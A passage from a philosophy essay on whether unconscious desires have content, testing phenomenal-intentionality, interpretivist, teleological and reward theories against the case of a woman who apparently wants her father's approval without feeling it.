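If both interpreters are ideal, what Anna wants is indeterminate, even if her feelings strongly favour approval. If only one is ideal, we need a reason for choosing that interpreter. The obvious reason is that the chosen interpreter gets cases like Anna's right, but this suggests that there was already a fact about what Anna wanted.

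Kriegel might compare desires with colours. We count daylight as a good light for judging colours partly because ripe tomatoes look red in it, and we can do this even if we believe that being red is just looking red in a good light. We use clear cases to choose the conditions, then rely on those conditions in unclear cases. This is a reasonable defence if there are enough clear cases that everyone agrees on. There are plenty among ordinary standing desires, but far fewer among disavowed ones.

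### What an imaginary interpreter adds

Kriegel has to explain why the interpreter would ascribe one content rather than another to a state. He suggests that she detects some feature the state has anyway, perhaps its causal connection with something in the world. Orlando replies that either the causal connections or the interpreter's charitable reasoning can determine content, but not both. If the interpreter merely records existing connections, she seems unnecessary.

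Orlando's choice may be too strict. On the view of colour just described, a tomato's surface reflects light in a certain way whether or not anyone is looking, but this makes it red only because of how it looks to people. Similarly, the pattern of Anna's feelings and conduct might determine *which* content her desire has, while the interpreter's conscious thought explains why it has any content at all. This would fill a gap in the network view, which has difficulty explaining why a state's role should make it about anything.

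But on the moderate phenomenal intentionality theory, Anna's unfelt desire has content only if it depends on some experience, and if no ideal interpreter exists, nobody has the experience it depends on. It may still be true that an interpreter *would* have the thought, just as a tomato on an uninhabited planet would look red to a visitor. But such facts normally hold because of what things are actually like, and this one seems to hold because of what Anna is like.

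Searle has a similar problem, because the conscious wish that gives Anna's desire its content may never occur. But the wish would at least be Anna's, and her own brain could produce it. Kriegel could answer that the interpreter takes account of Anna's actual experiences. That helps in Anna's case, but his definition doesn't require it. If a zombie Anna made the same telephone calls and felt nothing, her interpreter would have less evidence but could still find that one desire made best sense of the calls. The zombie would then have an unconscious desire with content, although neither she nor any actual interpreter had ever been conscious. Little would seem to be left of the idea that content comes from consciousness.

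Orlando also argues that interpretivism makes unconscious content less than real, since real things don't depend on anyone's capacity to make them so. Byrne's discussion of moral judgement suggests a reply. Suppose that something is good if and only if an ideal, impartial human observer would judge it good. If that observer is an idealisation of human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would stay the same even if people came to judge differently. Likewise, Anna's desire depends on an interpretation that nobody gets to choose, so it wouldn't change if her sister lost confidence or a therapist talked her round.

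### Pautz and the subject's own experience

Adam Pautz also thinks that the best interpretation determines what people believe and want, but his account doesn't require an interpreter. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (Pautz 2021), he argues that defenders of phenomenal intentionality need to say how conscious experience explains content. He proposes that a person's experiences give her reasons to believe and want certain things. Roughly, she has the beliefs and desires assigned by the interpretation that makes her most rational, given those reasons and what she is disposed to do.

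Pautz (2021) develops the idea in a symposium on a book by Robert Williams. In one example, Sally, an early human without language, sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Her experience gives her a reason to believe that something red and round is there, and none to believe that it is mud. So although her action would also make sense if she believed the tomato was a lump of mud and wanted to eat mud, it is better to interpret her as wanting to eat a tomato. Williams thinks her perception is about red, round things because of its biological function. Pautz thinks her reason for the belief comes from how the world consciously appears to her.

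Pleasures, pains, tastes and feelings can give her reasons to want things in the same way. Pautz says this explains why it is no accident that someone in terrible pain is apt to want it to stop. The pain itself is a reason to want it to stop, and desires tend to fit a person's reasons.

Pautz adds a *conscious-life constraint*. The beliefs and desires of a conscious being can't change radically unless there is a change in her experiences or in what she is disposed consciously to do or say. Suppose a starving man is devouring vanilla ice cream for the first time. For ten seconds, the hidden symbols in his brain get scrambled, and those that normally mean he will have something sweet are replaced by ones that mean he will have something bitter and disgusting. He notices nothing and goes on eating. If desires were hidden sentences in the brain, he would have wanted something disgusting for those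 ten seconds. Pautz thinks the man obviously went on wanting something sweet.

Anna's unconscious desire therefore can't consist in a hidden record of a childhood wish if the record makes no difference to what she feels or is ready to do. If another woman had exactly the same experiences and dispositions as Anna throughout her life, finding such a record in only one of their brains would not show that they wanted radically different things. Anna's relief and her telephone calls still support the claim that she wants her father's approval.

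The view is harder to apply to Anna than to someone in pain. Pain gives anyone a reason to want it to stop, but her father's grunt relieves Anna only because she already wants something from him, so her relief can hardly be her original reason for wanting it. A defender of Pautz's approach could say that the best assignment must also make her feelings reasonable, and that her relief is reasonable if she wants his approval and has just received it.

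Another difficulty is that the most rational desire may not be the one a person has. For a successful engineer of forty-one, wanting to know that her work is good seems more sensible than wanting a retired man to be pleased with her. If interpretation gives much weight to how sensible a desire is, it will tend to assign people respectable desires, but psychoanalysis is mostly about disreputable ones. Hopkins says that we would regard someone who acted on Freud's wishes about Irma as criminal or worse. Pautz allows a person's dispositions to outweigh her reasons, so he needn't make Anna more sensible than she is. But he needs some way to decide how much each should count, and Kriegel's interpreter, being charitable, faces the same decision.

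Language complicates Anna's case as well. Pautz favours interpretation for basic beliefs and desires, but he argues that people without a language couldn't have very sophisticated ones. For example, nobody can describe a situation in which Sally would believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. A wish for a father to smile may be basic enough for Sally, but a wish for him to approve of the way Anna designed a pier probably isn't. On this approach, the sentences Anna would accept may therefore help to determine whether she has that wish, and she would reject "I want his approval". Her descriptions of exactly what he said about the pier and how the week went afterwards may be more useful.

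Kriegel and Pautz would often agree about what someone wants, but they disagree about whose consciousness matters. For Kriegel, Anna's desire gets its content from an imaginary observer's conscious thought, and her experiences are part of the observer's evidence. For Pautz, Anna's experiences matter directly, because they give her the reasons that her desires have to fit. The zombie has no such experiences, so it lacks the reasons that come from them. Pautz's approach is therefore closer to the original idea that a person's states are about things because she is conscious.

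### Trees and thermostats

The number of rings in a tree trunk matches the tree's age in years. Kriegel notes that the rings can represent this age to a botanist, but only because the botanist has a separate thought about them. An ideal interpreter would also know about the match. If she is disposed to think of the rings as meaning that the tree is eighty years old, the rings seem to have that content, even if nobody ever cuts down the tree.

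That may be harmless for rings, but the same reasoning applies to Anna's thermostat. If the interpreter would say, as Anna does, that the thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees, then the thermostat has a desire with derived content, and many other machines might too. As-if content would disappear, because anything we could usefully describe as wanting something would really want it.

Kriegel could reply that a perfectly rational interpreter wouldn't describe the thermostat in this way. She knows exactly how the switch works, so she gains nothing by talking about what it wants. But she also knows exactly how Anna's neurons work. People speak of desires partly because they can't follow what happens in one another's brains, but the ideal interpreter can. If she ascribes desires only where doing so helps her predict what will happen, she will ascribe none to Anna either.

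The interpreter needs another reason to treat Anna and the thermostat differently. Complexity might help, since Anna's desire works together with many beliefs and the thermostat's switch works with none, but a zombie or a sufficiently complex machine would also meet that condition. Pautz's approach suggests a clearer difference. Anna's experiences give her reasons, so there is something for an interpretation to make sense of, whereas nothing appears to a thermostat. An interpreter who ascribed desires only to beings with experiences would ascribe none to the thermostat or the zombie. She would also assign no content to the shopping list, which has no experiences either, so Kriegel would again need a separate theory of what the word "milk" means.

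## Unconscious desires with no content, or with experience of their own

Searle, the network theorists and Kriegel all hold that Anna's unfelt desire can get its content from conscious states. Pitt argues in *The Quality of Thought* (2024) that nothing can get content this way. If content is a matter of what it is like to be in a state, then a state that is like nothing has no content, whatever its connections and whoever interprets it. Someone who agrees can say either that Anna's desire has no content or that there is something it is like to have it. Pitt thinks both answers are coherent, but if he had to choose, he would say that unconscious states have no content.

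### Why a state might be unable to borrow content

Pitt's main argument concerns intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself and not because of its relations to other things. What an experience is like is intrinsic to it. On Pitt's view, the content of a thought just is what it is like to think it, so content must be intrinsic too and can't come from a relation. Interpreting a brain state as a wish for approval therefore doesn't make it one, just as interpreting someone as being in pain doesn't put her in pain.

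This counts equally against every account of borrowed content. Kriegel's interpreter does not change the state she interprets. Causal links to conscious states don't change an unconscious state either, even on the account Horgan and Graham proposed in 2012, in which conscious states are "anchor points" and unfelt states have whatever contents make best sense of the rest of the network. Declan Smithies holds that an unconscious belief is a disposition to make a conscious judgement and inherits the judgement's content. His view doesn't require the belief itself to become conscious, so it avoids one difficulty with Searle's principle. Pitt replies that we can pick out a state by the judgement it would cause without the state's having that judgement's content.

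Against Searle, Pitt asks whether an unconscious desire has the same aspectual shape as a conscious one. If it does, Searle has confused having a property with being able to produce it. If its aspectual shape is a different property, either that property is not enough for content, and unconscious desires have none, or it is enough, and a state can have content without consciousness. Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, compares Searle's view to saying that an unlit bomb is in some sense exploding now, because it would explode if someone lit the fuse.

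Searle's comparison with poison supports his use of the word "desire", but not his claim that unconscious desires have content. A bomb is explosive before it goes off, but it is not yet exploding. Similarly, Anna's brain might be able to produce a wish about her father without now being in a state that is about him.

Galen Strawson proposed instead, in 2010, that unconscious mental events can have content if past conscious thinking helped to form the dispositions behind them. Anna presumably wanted her father's approval consciously as a girl, so her unconscious desire might qualify. Pitt objects that the early experience could give her present state content only by leaving it with an intrinsic feature sufficient for content. But then it is unclear why only a conscious state could have produced that feature.

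These objections depend on the premise that content is always intrinsic, but many real properties are not. A banknote is worth ten pounds only because of what people will do with it, and that value is real even though the paper is no different from a good forgery. A defender of derived content can say that Anna's relief has its content intrinsically, while her desire has content in the way the banknote has value. Pitt can reject this only by assuming the strong version of the phenomenal intentionality theory, which the arguments about duplicates and about accuracy do not establish.

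Vitasovic (2016), in *Unconscious Content*, rejects the compromise for a different reason. She thinks that anyone who accepts derived content has abandoned the theory, whose attraction was that experience settles exactly what a state is about. Content that depends on an interpreter may be left unsettled. She also asks why we shouldn't allow hundreds of kinds of intentionality if we allow a second. Exactness is already a problem for Kriegel, but other theorists can say that only original content must be exact. And a theory can allow many ways of borrowing content, as Bourget's does, while tracing all of it to one source.

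### Having a desire without being in a contentful state

In another work, Strawson gave a simpler account of belief. "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state," he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but to be disposed to be in one. Strawson can therefore agree that Bourget, while asleep, believes that monkeys like bananas, although nothing in him is then about monkeys.

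Strawson's account extends naturally to desire. Even while asleep, Anna wants to keep her flat, because she is disposed to want consciously to keep it. The words "to keep her flat" describe what she would consciously wish for, not what any present state of hers is about. But her desire for approval is no easier to explain than it was for Searle, since she is disposed to deny it when asked what she wants. Strawson's account would have to include other dispositions, such as her tendency to feel relief when her father grunts his agreement, and it would need a way to decide which ones count.

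Angela Mendelovici also denies that standing desires are about anything, but she offers a substitute for the content they lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she distinguishes genuine intentionality, which is always a matter of experience, from *derived representation*, which is not strictly intentionality but covers the rich contents we ordinarily attribute to people. She needs the distinction for conscious thoughts as well, because she believes the experience of thinking does not provide all the content we suppose our thoughts to have.

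This makes Anna's desire less peculiar. Approval is a fairly abstract idea, so when Anna consciously thinks that she doesn't need her father's approval, much of what we take her to be thinking is presumably derived representation, as the desire she is denying may be. Someone who accepts Mendelovici's view and dismisses the sister's claim merely because it concerns derived representation must also dismiss much of Anna's denial.

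### Pitt's encodings

Pitt points out that a computer's hard drive contains no photographs, only encodings from which a suitable program and screen can produce them. A different program could use the same encodings to produce music. Pitt thinks that unfelt brain states are related to conscious thoughts as these encodings are to photographs. Some of these states encode content, but none of them has any content itself, original or derived.

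He also uses the comparison to explain how unconscious processes can seem intelligent. A program can turn a black-and-white photograph into a colour one by changing the code, although nothing inside the computer is coloured. Similarly, the brain could move from one encoding to another in a sequence that matches a sensible train of thought, without anyone thinking. This would explain how someone can go to bed stuck on a problem and wake up with the solution.

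Pitt must then explain how the brain acquired such well-organised processes. He thinks natural selection could account for some of them, but not for those that match our finest distinctions. Everything triangular is also three-sided, so no animal's ancestors could have met a triangle that was not three-sided, and evolution could not have produced a mechanism that detects one property but not the other. Yet we can distinguish the two ideas in conscious thought. Pitt concludes that conscious thought must help to train the brain, as practice trains a pianist's hands.

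One of Pitt's examples comes from elementary logic, where a statement of the form "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. A student finds this odd, and at first has to recall the rule and apply it step by step. After enough practice, the right answer simply occurs to her. On his account, a chain of encodings has replaced the conscious inference, and the encodings are linked as they are because of her earlier conscious thoughts.

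Pitt gives a similar account of repression. A man forces a hideous desire about his parents out of his mind, but an encoding of it persists, and his brain processes this into encodings of intentions. When these are about to produce conscious intentions, the man becomes very anxious and feels compelled to wash his hands every five minutes. Pitt offers this as an outline and doesn't say how the man represses the desire.

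The outline fits Anna fairly well. She says that at university she stopped minding what her father thought, so she did mind before then. Her conscious wish could have left an encoding that still helps to produce her telephone calls and her good and bad weeks. Whether psychologists could accept such explanations in general is a separate matter.

### What Anna's sister would be getting right

Even if Pitt is right, what Anna's sister says is still worth saying, because an encoding is always of something. Suppose that Anna's encoding came from a conscious wish for approval, and would produce such a wish if she ever brought it to mind. Then her sister is right to talk about approval, and someone who said that Anna wanted reassurance would be wrong. No conscious wish shaped the thermostat's switch, and the switch couldn't produce one, so nothing comparable makes it correct to say that the thermostat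 wants the room at twenty degrees.

This makes Pitt's view look close to those he rejects. He and Strawson, as of Strawson's 2010 proposal, could agree that Anna once had a conscious wish and that it shaped the brain state that now influences her, but they would disagree about whether to call that state contentful. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the dispute over standing states may be partly terminological. Most participants think that such states are dispositions to have conscious ones, but they differ over whether those dispositions count as intentional.

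Pitt's view of language is further evidence that the disagreement is partly about words. He holds that only our experience of language has meaning, not marks or sounds. On his view, then, "milk" on Anna's shopping list isn't about milk. Most people would say it obviously is, and they would be satisfied to learn that Anna's desire is about approval in the same sense. Pitt would object to their use of "about", but he needn't deny anything else they believe about the list or Anna.

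The dispute isn't entirely verbal, though. If Anna's desire has no content, it has no satisfaction condition either. Her father tells an old friend how proud he is of her, which would have fulfilled the wish she had as a girl, but he dies before she hears of it. On Pitt's view, this fulfills no desire she has at forty-one, because her unconscious state isn't for anything. A defender of derived content can say that she got what she wanted without knowing it.

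Denying that unconscious desires have content also fails to remove the difficulty of choosing between approval and reassurance. Pitt emphasises that what an encoding yields depends on what is used to decode it. If Anna might come to feel either wish, depending on whether she talked to her sister or to a therapist, it is unclear which one her brain state encodes. The state's origin may not settle the matter, because when Anna was a girl who wanted her father to be pleased with her drawings, she may not have distinguished his approval from being good at drawing. Her early wish would then be no more exact than the state it left behind.

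### Qualities without awareness

Coleman thinks that theorists have eliminated unconscious content, or made it merely potential, because they wrongly assume that every mental quality must be conscious. By a mental quality he means something like the reddishness of seeing red or the hurtfulness of pain. He wants to hold that the mind is essentially a matter of intentionality, that intentionality rests on such qualities, and that some of the mind is unconscious. These claims are compatible if a person can have mental qualities without being aware of them.

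Coleman offers two analogies for how consciousness might reveal mental qualities that are already there. We ordinarily suppose that a sunset stays red when we close our eyes, and a strip of film is as colourful in its can as in front of the projector lamp.

Many philosophers say that mental qualities cannot, by definition, exist without consciousness. Coleman replies that we may identify mental qualities by being conscious of them even though they can exist without our being conscious of them, in the same way that people first identified water as the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes, but it turned out to be H₂O, some of which is neither clear nor drinkable. Strawson has compared a quality without consciousness to the bending of a branch without the branch. Coleman answers that things other than branches can bend. Siewert argues that the experiences of yellow and blue differ in how things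 look to someone, and that no unconscious states could differ in that way. Coleman suggests that how a thing looks combines a quality with the person's awareness of it, and that the quality could occur alone.

These replies make it plausible that the idea isn't contradictory, but they don't show that it is true. Coleman argues for it on the grounds that it unifies the mind. Conscious reasoning often skips steps, and people act without being able to say why. If unconscious states have the same kind of qualities and content as conscious ones, a single train of thought can pass out of awareness and back again. But Pitt's encodings are also meant to fill these gaps, and they don't require unnoticed experience.

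For Anna, the hidden qualities would also have to be the right kind. Unnoticed reddishness wouldn't make her desire a desire for her father's approval, and unnoticed longing might be longing for almost anything. The account therefore needs thinking to have an experience of its own, which is disputed. Coleman leaves the question open when he mentions qualities of thought, "if such there be". Those who believe in this experience usually ask readers to look for it in themselves, but nobody can do that with an experience that escapes awareness.

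### The evidence from blindsight

Pitt looks for evidence of unconscious experience in blindsight. In Lawrence Weiskrantz's experiments, people with blindsight did far better than chance at guessing whether a light had flashed in the region where they reported seeing nothing. Some could guess how an irregular figure continued into the blind region when they saw only half of it.

The obvious explanation for blindsight is that information from the eyes reaches other parts of people's brains without producing any experience. Pitt suggests that people with blindsight may instead have experience they are unaware of. People with complete achromatopsia, who see only in black, white and grey, may be unable to tell a red thing from a black one. Others can, apparently because the two colours look different to them. Some people with blindsight also seem able to tell colours apart in the blind region,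 according to a 1990 study by Petra Stoerig and Alan Cowey. If colour experience gives everyone else this ability, perhaps it does the same for them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people with the usual inherited form of complete achromatopsia lack the information that distinguishes red from black as well as the experience. The colour-sensitive cells in their eyes don't work, so the information never reaches the brain. Comparing them with others therefore can't show whether the information or the experience matters.

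Pitt anticipates the suggestion that only information is missing. He cites Diana Raffman's argument that we can distinguish many more shades than we have concepts for, so at least some of our information about colour takes the form of experience. But a paint-matching machine also distinguishes shades it has no concepts of, presumably without experience. Pitt accepts that an opponent can explain blindsight by such a non-conceptual process, and says his own argument is not conclusive.

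### The evidence from nearly identical shades

Pitt's other argument starts with three colour chips. Nobody can see any difference between the first and the second, or between the second and the third, but the first and the third look different. If the first two were exactly the same colour, the second would also look different from the third. So the first two must differ in colour, although nobody can see the difference.

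Now suppose the same thing happens with three patches of colour in a dream. By the same reasoning, the first two patches differ, although the dreamer isn't conscious of any difference. But the patches are her own experiences, so Pitt concludes that an experience can have a quality that the person having it is unaware of.

One objection is that a chip can differ from how it looks, whereas an experience simply is how things look. Pitt replies that the middle patch would then have to be two colours at once, since it looks the same as each of its neighbours and they look different from each other. To avoid this, he says, we must allow that an experience can consciously appear different from how it is.

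Howard Robinson's solution to the puzzle about chips suggests an easier solution to the dream case. He thinks the middle chip looks slightly different depending on which neighbour we compare it with. Likewise, the dreamer might experience the middle patch slightly differently when she compares it with the first patch than when she compares it with the third. Pitt accepts that the appearance may change, but he says at least one of the appearances must be mistaken about the patch's real colour. That is true of a chip, which stays the same while we look from one neighbour to the other. But a patch in a dream may have no colour apart from how it appears at each moment, in which case neither appearance is mistaken.

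David Chalmers and Andrew Lee have each suggested to Pitt that the difference between the patches might be conscious but undetected. Pitt thinks this is contradictory, because on his view a person is automatically aware of everything in her conscious experience. Someone who disagrees could say that Anna consciously wants her father's approval but hasn't noticed that she does. Pitt also admits that only psychologists could tell us whether such series occur within experience, and that he may have no philosophical answer to someone who doubts that they do.

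Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people can miss a difference too small to see. That is very different from Anna's case, in which a wish influences an entire afternoon and she can't find it when she looks for it.

### Whose experience it would be

Pitt also suggests that Anna's wish may be conscious, but not conscious *for her*. He asks you to imagine that surgeons have connected your brain to that of a woman called Penelope. You aren't aware of her thoughts, but you occasionally do things because of what she wants. The surgeons then replace half of your brain with half of hers. You are now rather like someone whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, and who appears to have two centres of consciousness. We say that both centres belong to the same person, so Pitt thinks we could also say that Penelope's thoughts have become yours. Perhaps parts of an ordinary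 brain have conscious thoughts of this kind.

Vitasovic objects that this leaves out the person who is supposed to have these thoughts. Suppose surgeons implant in your brain a piece of a friend's advice that you heard but never took, and you are unaware of it. She thinks the advice wouldn't become your thought, even if it affected your behaviour. If it made you move your arm and spill your coffee, you would notice the spill and think about it, but you would have had no part in the thought that caused it. For a state to be conscious for you, it has to be like something *for you*, and Penelope's thoughts are like something only for her.

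The objection leads to a dilemma about Anna. If there is a second subject in her head who longs for their father's approval, then someone feels the wish, but it isn't Anna, and her sister was talking about Anna. If there is no second subject, the longing is an experience that nobody is having. Pitt allows for this, since he leaves open whether consciousness needs a self. But it is hard to understand what longing would be like if there were nobody for whom it was like anything. Coleman's view is less exposed to this objection, because he doesn't say that the unconscious quality is like anything for anyone until the person becomes aware of it. But it is then less clear that he is still talking about experience.

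Vitasovic nevertheless wants to keep unconscious experience. She proposes that being "for me" comes in degrees, and that a state can have a little of it by being integrated with the rest of a person's mental life. Anna's desire does seem better integrated than the implanted advice. It works together with her beliefs about bridges, shapes her plans, and affects how she feels after a telephone call. But if integration makes the desire hers, a network theorist can give the same explanation without adding unconscious experience.

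Vitasovic (2019) suggests in *Structure of Phenomenally Intentional States* that unconscious states have definite contents but unsettled attitudes. Her reason is that conduct may fit two attitudes to one content, just as it may fit one attitude to two contents. For example, a man's conduct may not settle whether he is seeing a rabbit or imagining one. On this view, Anna's state would definitely be about her father's approval, but there might be no fact about whether she wanted it, expected it or was afraid of losing it.

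Vitasovic concedes that saying the content is unsettled would explain behaviour equally well, so her proposal gives us no reason to choose approval over reassurance. She also suspects that desire is an exception, perhaps because it is the default attitude for unconscious states or because it is especially closely connected with action. In that case, both the content and the attitude of Anna's desire would be definite, but we would still need to know what made them so.

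### What could count as evidence, and the problem of sleep

Block asked how anyone could know that Freudian desires are unfelt. It is at least as hard to show that they are felt. Anna's report is evidence that hers is not, and her conduct would be the same if Pitt were right about encodings. Coleman says we may identify a mental quality by its role, such as enabling someone to tell things apart, or by the intrinsic character that we know from being conscious of it. If the role is enough, evidence is easy to find, because Anna's state already does much of what a felt wish would do. But then the account is close to theories that explain content by what a state does. If the intrinsic character is essential, her conduct would not show that the quality was there.

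Memory might help a little. Suppose Anna accepts her sister's view and says she now realises she had the feeling all along, whenever she waited for her father to pick up the telephone. Her memory would be better evidence if she could describe details she had no reason to invent, such as exactly when the feeling faded during a call, and if these matched recordings of her voice or pulse. But people who accept a new account of their lives often remember the past differently, and she might sincerely misremember a tightness in her chest as a wish for his approval.

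Brain scans have a similar weakness. If neuroscientists found in Anna the activity that normally accompanies a felt wish, this would be some evidence that she felt one. But they would have learned which activity to look for by studying people who could report their wishes, so the activity might be a sign that a person can report a wish rather than that she feels it.

Even good evidence would probably apply only to particular moments, such as the afternoon when Anna turns down a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Bourget and Pitt among those who think that people may have experiences of which they are unaware, but this suggestion is about occurring states. Nobody seems to have extended it to standing desires, and the extension would be hard to believe. Anna wants to keep her flat even while she is in dreamless sleep. If this desire had its own experience, so would her desire to see her sister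 at Christmas and thousands of other desires and beliefs, all at the same time and for years.

Someone attracted to hidden experience would do better to combine it with one of the other accounts. Perhaps Anna has an unnoticed wish for her father's approval whenever she posts him a drawing, and is merely disposed to have it at other times. Strawson could say that she has the desire throughout, although she is in a contentful state only when she has the wish. Searle's account would also improve, because the conscious wish that gives her standing desire its content would be one she regularly has, not one she might never have. But we would need evidence that Anna has these wishes and that they are for approval, and neither her reports nor her conduct provides it.

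## Theories on which desires have content without consciousness

Every account so far starts from conscious states and tries to explain Anna's unfelt desire in terms of them. In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini rejects this starting point, calling the phenomenal intentionality theory a nonstarter "for the obvious reason that much intentionality is unconscious". He would explain unconscious states first and bring in consciousness only for conscious ones. If people have as many standing beliefs and desires as they seem to, and if early vision represents surfaces, then most states with content are unfelt.

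Dennis Polis, a reader of Piccinini's post, replied that someone can be thirsty before she realises it, but that until then her thirst is only a state of her body. An amoeba, too, may look for food differently when it is short of it. To answer this, Piccinini has to explain what makes a bodily state a desire for something, not just repeat that unconscious desires exist. Several proposed explanations do not appeal to experience.

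### Desires and their functions

*Tracking* theories explain content by causal, informational or historical links between a state and things around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Jerry Fodor and Karen Neander among their defenders. On the simplest version, a state in an animal's brain is about water if it occurs because water is near. This suits beliefs but not desires, because an animal often wants water most when there is none nearby. To explain the content of desires, a tracking theorist has to look at what they bring about.

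But a desire can cause things that it is not a desire for. A thirsty gazelle that goes to the river may meet a lion there. Teleological theories, of which Millikan's and David Papineau's are the best known, exclude the lion from the desire's content by appealing to *function*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, since animals have hearts today only because their ancestors' hearts pumped. Similarly, when a gazelle loses water, a brain state arises that, together with what the gazelle knows about the landscape, sends it to the river to drink. Earlier gazelles in this state sometimes met lions, but the species has kept the state because it got them water. Getting water is therefore the state's function, and on these theories water is what the gazelle wants.

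This explanation doesn't depend on what thirst feels like, so it would apply equally to an animal that felt nothing. It also allows for unfulfilled desires. If the gazelle dies beside a dry river bed, its desire has failed to do what it is for, as a heart does when it stops.

Drinking also helped earlier gazelles survive and have young, so why is thirst a desire for water rather than for survival or young? A defender can answer that hunger and fear have these effects too, and that only thirst contributes to them by getting water. This answer rules out survival and young well enough, but it doesn't determine whether the desire is for water or for H₂O, and the argument from content determinacy relies on pairs like this.

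Natural selection can't have given Anna a desire about her father in particular. It might have given children a general tendency to seek their parents' approval, since children whose parents are pleased with them probably get better care, but this is speculation. Learning, which Dretske emphasised, offers a more direct explanation. As a girl, Anna kept doing some things because of what followed. Suppose she kept drawing because it pleased her father. Then the state that drives her drawing has persisted because it won his approval, and winning his approval is what the state is for. If she instead kept drawing because it showed her that she was good at something, the state is for reassurance.

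Anna's conduct at forty-one fits both descriptions, but her childhood may fit only one. Perhaps she gave up the violin, which she played well but her father ignored, and kept making clumsy sketches that he liked to look at. Such facts may settle what she wants even if everyone has forgotten them. Pitt also appeals to Anna's past, but he needs an earlier conscious wish, whereas a teleological theorist needs only a history of what worked. If her father's praise always came with evidence that the drawing was good, though, her history doesn't settle what she wants either.

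The teleological theory has the strange consequence that a being whose states have no history wants nothing. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a perfect copy of a man. A copy of Anna made this way would telephone Anna's father and feel relief when he grunted, but on this theory she would have no desires. Most people would probably say that she had at least Anna's conscious wishes. Teleological theorists can reply that they are explaining what desires in fact are, and that accidental copies don't occur. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality limit their own theory to actual states in the same way.

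### What makes the behaviour stop

Bertrand Russell proposed an older theory in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), on which an animal wants whatever ends its restlessness. A hungry animal, for example, is restless until it eats, so it wants to eat. Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, this theory would imply that he had wanted the punch.

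Russell's theory also goes wrong when someone gets what she wants but the behavior her desire causes continues. Anna wants her father's approval. He tells his old friend how proud he is of her, but she goes on worrying about her drawings because she doesn't know this. Russell would have to say that she still lacks what she wanted, and therefore that she wanted to hear of her father's approval, not simply to have it.

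Appealing to function helps here too. A thirsty animal stops drinking before much of the water has reached its blood, because its mouth, throat and stomach signal that it has drunk. If it wanted whatever stops the drinking, it would want a wet throat. But animals have come to rely on these signals only because they usually indicate that water will soon reach the blood, so a teleological theorist can say that the desire is for water. The grunt that settles Anna for weeks presumably also works as a sign. It may indicate that her father is pleased with her or that her bridge will stand, and we can't tell which from the fact that it settles her.

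### Desire as a matter of reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder gives learning an even larger role. He thinks that to want something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward. A reward is whatever triggers a certain learning signal, which strengthens the habits that led to the reward. In people, he thinks, dopamine carries this signal. Desires also usually move people to act and please them when satisfied, but Schroeder thinks neither effect is what makes something a desire.

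Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues studied dopamine cells in monkeys. At first the cells fired when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice followed the light, their activity fell when the juice was due. The signal therefore reflects how much better or worse things are than the animal expected.

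Schroeder's theory accounts for some cases that theories based on action or pleasure have trouble explaining. A woman can want fine weather for her sister's wedding even though she can't do anything about it. And a woman who gets the promotion she has wanted for years may feel nothing because she was sure of getting it.

On this view, what Anna wants depends on which events teach her. If warm words from her father would strengthen her habit of sending him drawings even when she knew the design was poor, while the admired designer's praise would leave all her habits unchanged, that would suggest that she wants approval. But one such observation isn't enough. The monkeys' cells responded to the light because it predicted juice, and the monkeys presumably didn't want the light for its own sake. Her father's approval may likewise reward Anna only because it has always predicted that her work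 was good. A light that stops predicting juice gradually loses its effect. If her father went on praising bridges that she knew to be bad, and his praise never lost its effect, it would be hard to argue that she wanted it only as a sign of something else.

Anna's brain can treat her father's approval as a reward only if it can already represent his approval, and reward doesn't explain that ability. So Schroeder explains why her state is a desire, but he needs a tracking theory or something similar to explain what the desire is about.

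### Interpretation without a conscious source

Dennett's and Davidson's theories do not require the conscious thoughts that Kriegel's interpreter needs. Dennett's example is a chess-playing computer. As Byrne explains, the computer is too complicated for its physical make-up or design to be much use in practice for predicting its moves. It is easier to treat it as an intelligent opponent and say, for instance, that it thinks it ought to get its queen out early. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*.

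Byrne finds it unclear whether Dennett meant in 1971 that talk of beliefs and desires was true or merely convenient. By 1979 Dennett held that someone believes something if the belief belongs to the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour, and that there is nothing more to believing than this. We can say the same of desire. On this view, if Anna's sister can predict the telephone calls and the refused jobs better by supposing that Anna wants approval than by supposing that she wants reassurance, then Anna wants approval, whether or not anybody has ever felt anything.

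Dennett's interpreter uses our ordinary methods of understanding one another and never misapplies them. Davidson's interpreter is more like a scientist in a completely unfamiliar land, who knows only, for example, that someone wrote "es regnet" when it was raining, and has to work out the person's language and beliefs together. Davidson's approach therefore gives more weight to what Anna says, including her denial.

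Davidson later compared describing a belief or desire to giving a temperature. On this view, as Davies (1999) explains in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, we specify a psychological state by its place in a "measurement space", as we specify how hot something is by its place on a scale. Some differences between interpretations are then harmless, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. But a desire for approval and a desire for reassurance can't be two descriptions of one fact, because the father's words to his old friend fulfil one and not the other.

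Kriegel made the interpreter's thoughts conscious partly because they need content of their own. David Lewis avoided the problem by treating the interpreter as dispensable. In a passage that Byrne quotes, Lewis says his question about a person's beliefs and desires is "how do the facts determine these facts?" and not how anyone could find them out. On this approach, a person has whatever beliefs and desires best fit the facts about her, whether or not anyone works out which they are. Pautz's account is a version of this approach that counts a person's experiences among the most important facts. Someone who leaves experiences out can still use the method.

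A defender of phenomenal intentionality may answer that successful prediction shows only as-if content. Peacocke imagined a brainless human body that a computer on Mars makes behave exactly as a person would, and he denied that it believes or wants anything. Byrne thinks this verdict is debatable, but says interpretivists could accept it by telling the interpreter about any internal facts that would rule out beliefs and desires. They would then need a rule that excludes the body controlled from Mars without excluding Anna or simply requiring consciousness.

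### More than one kind of aboutness

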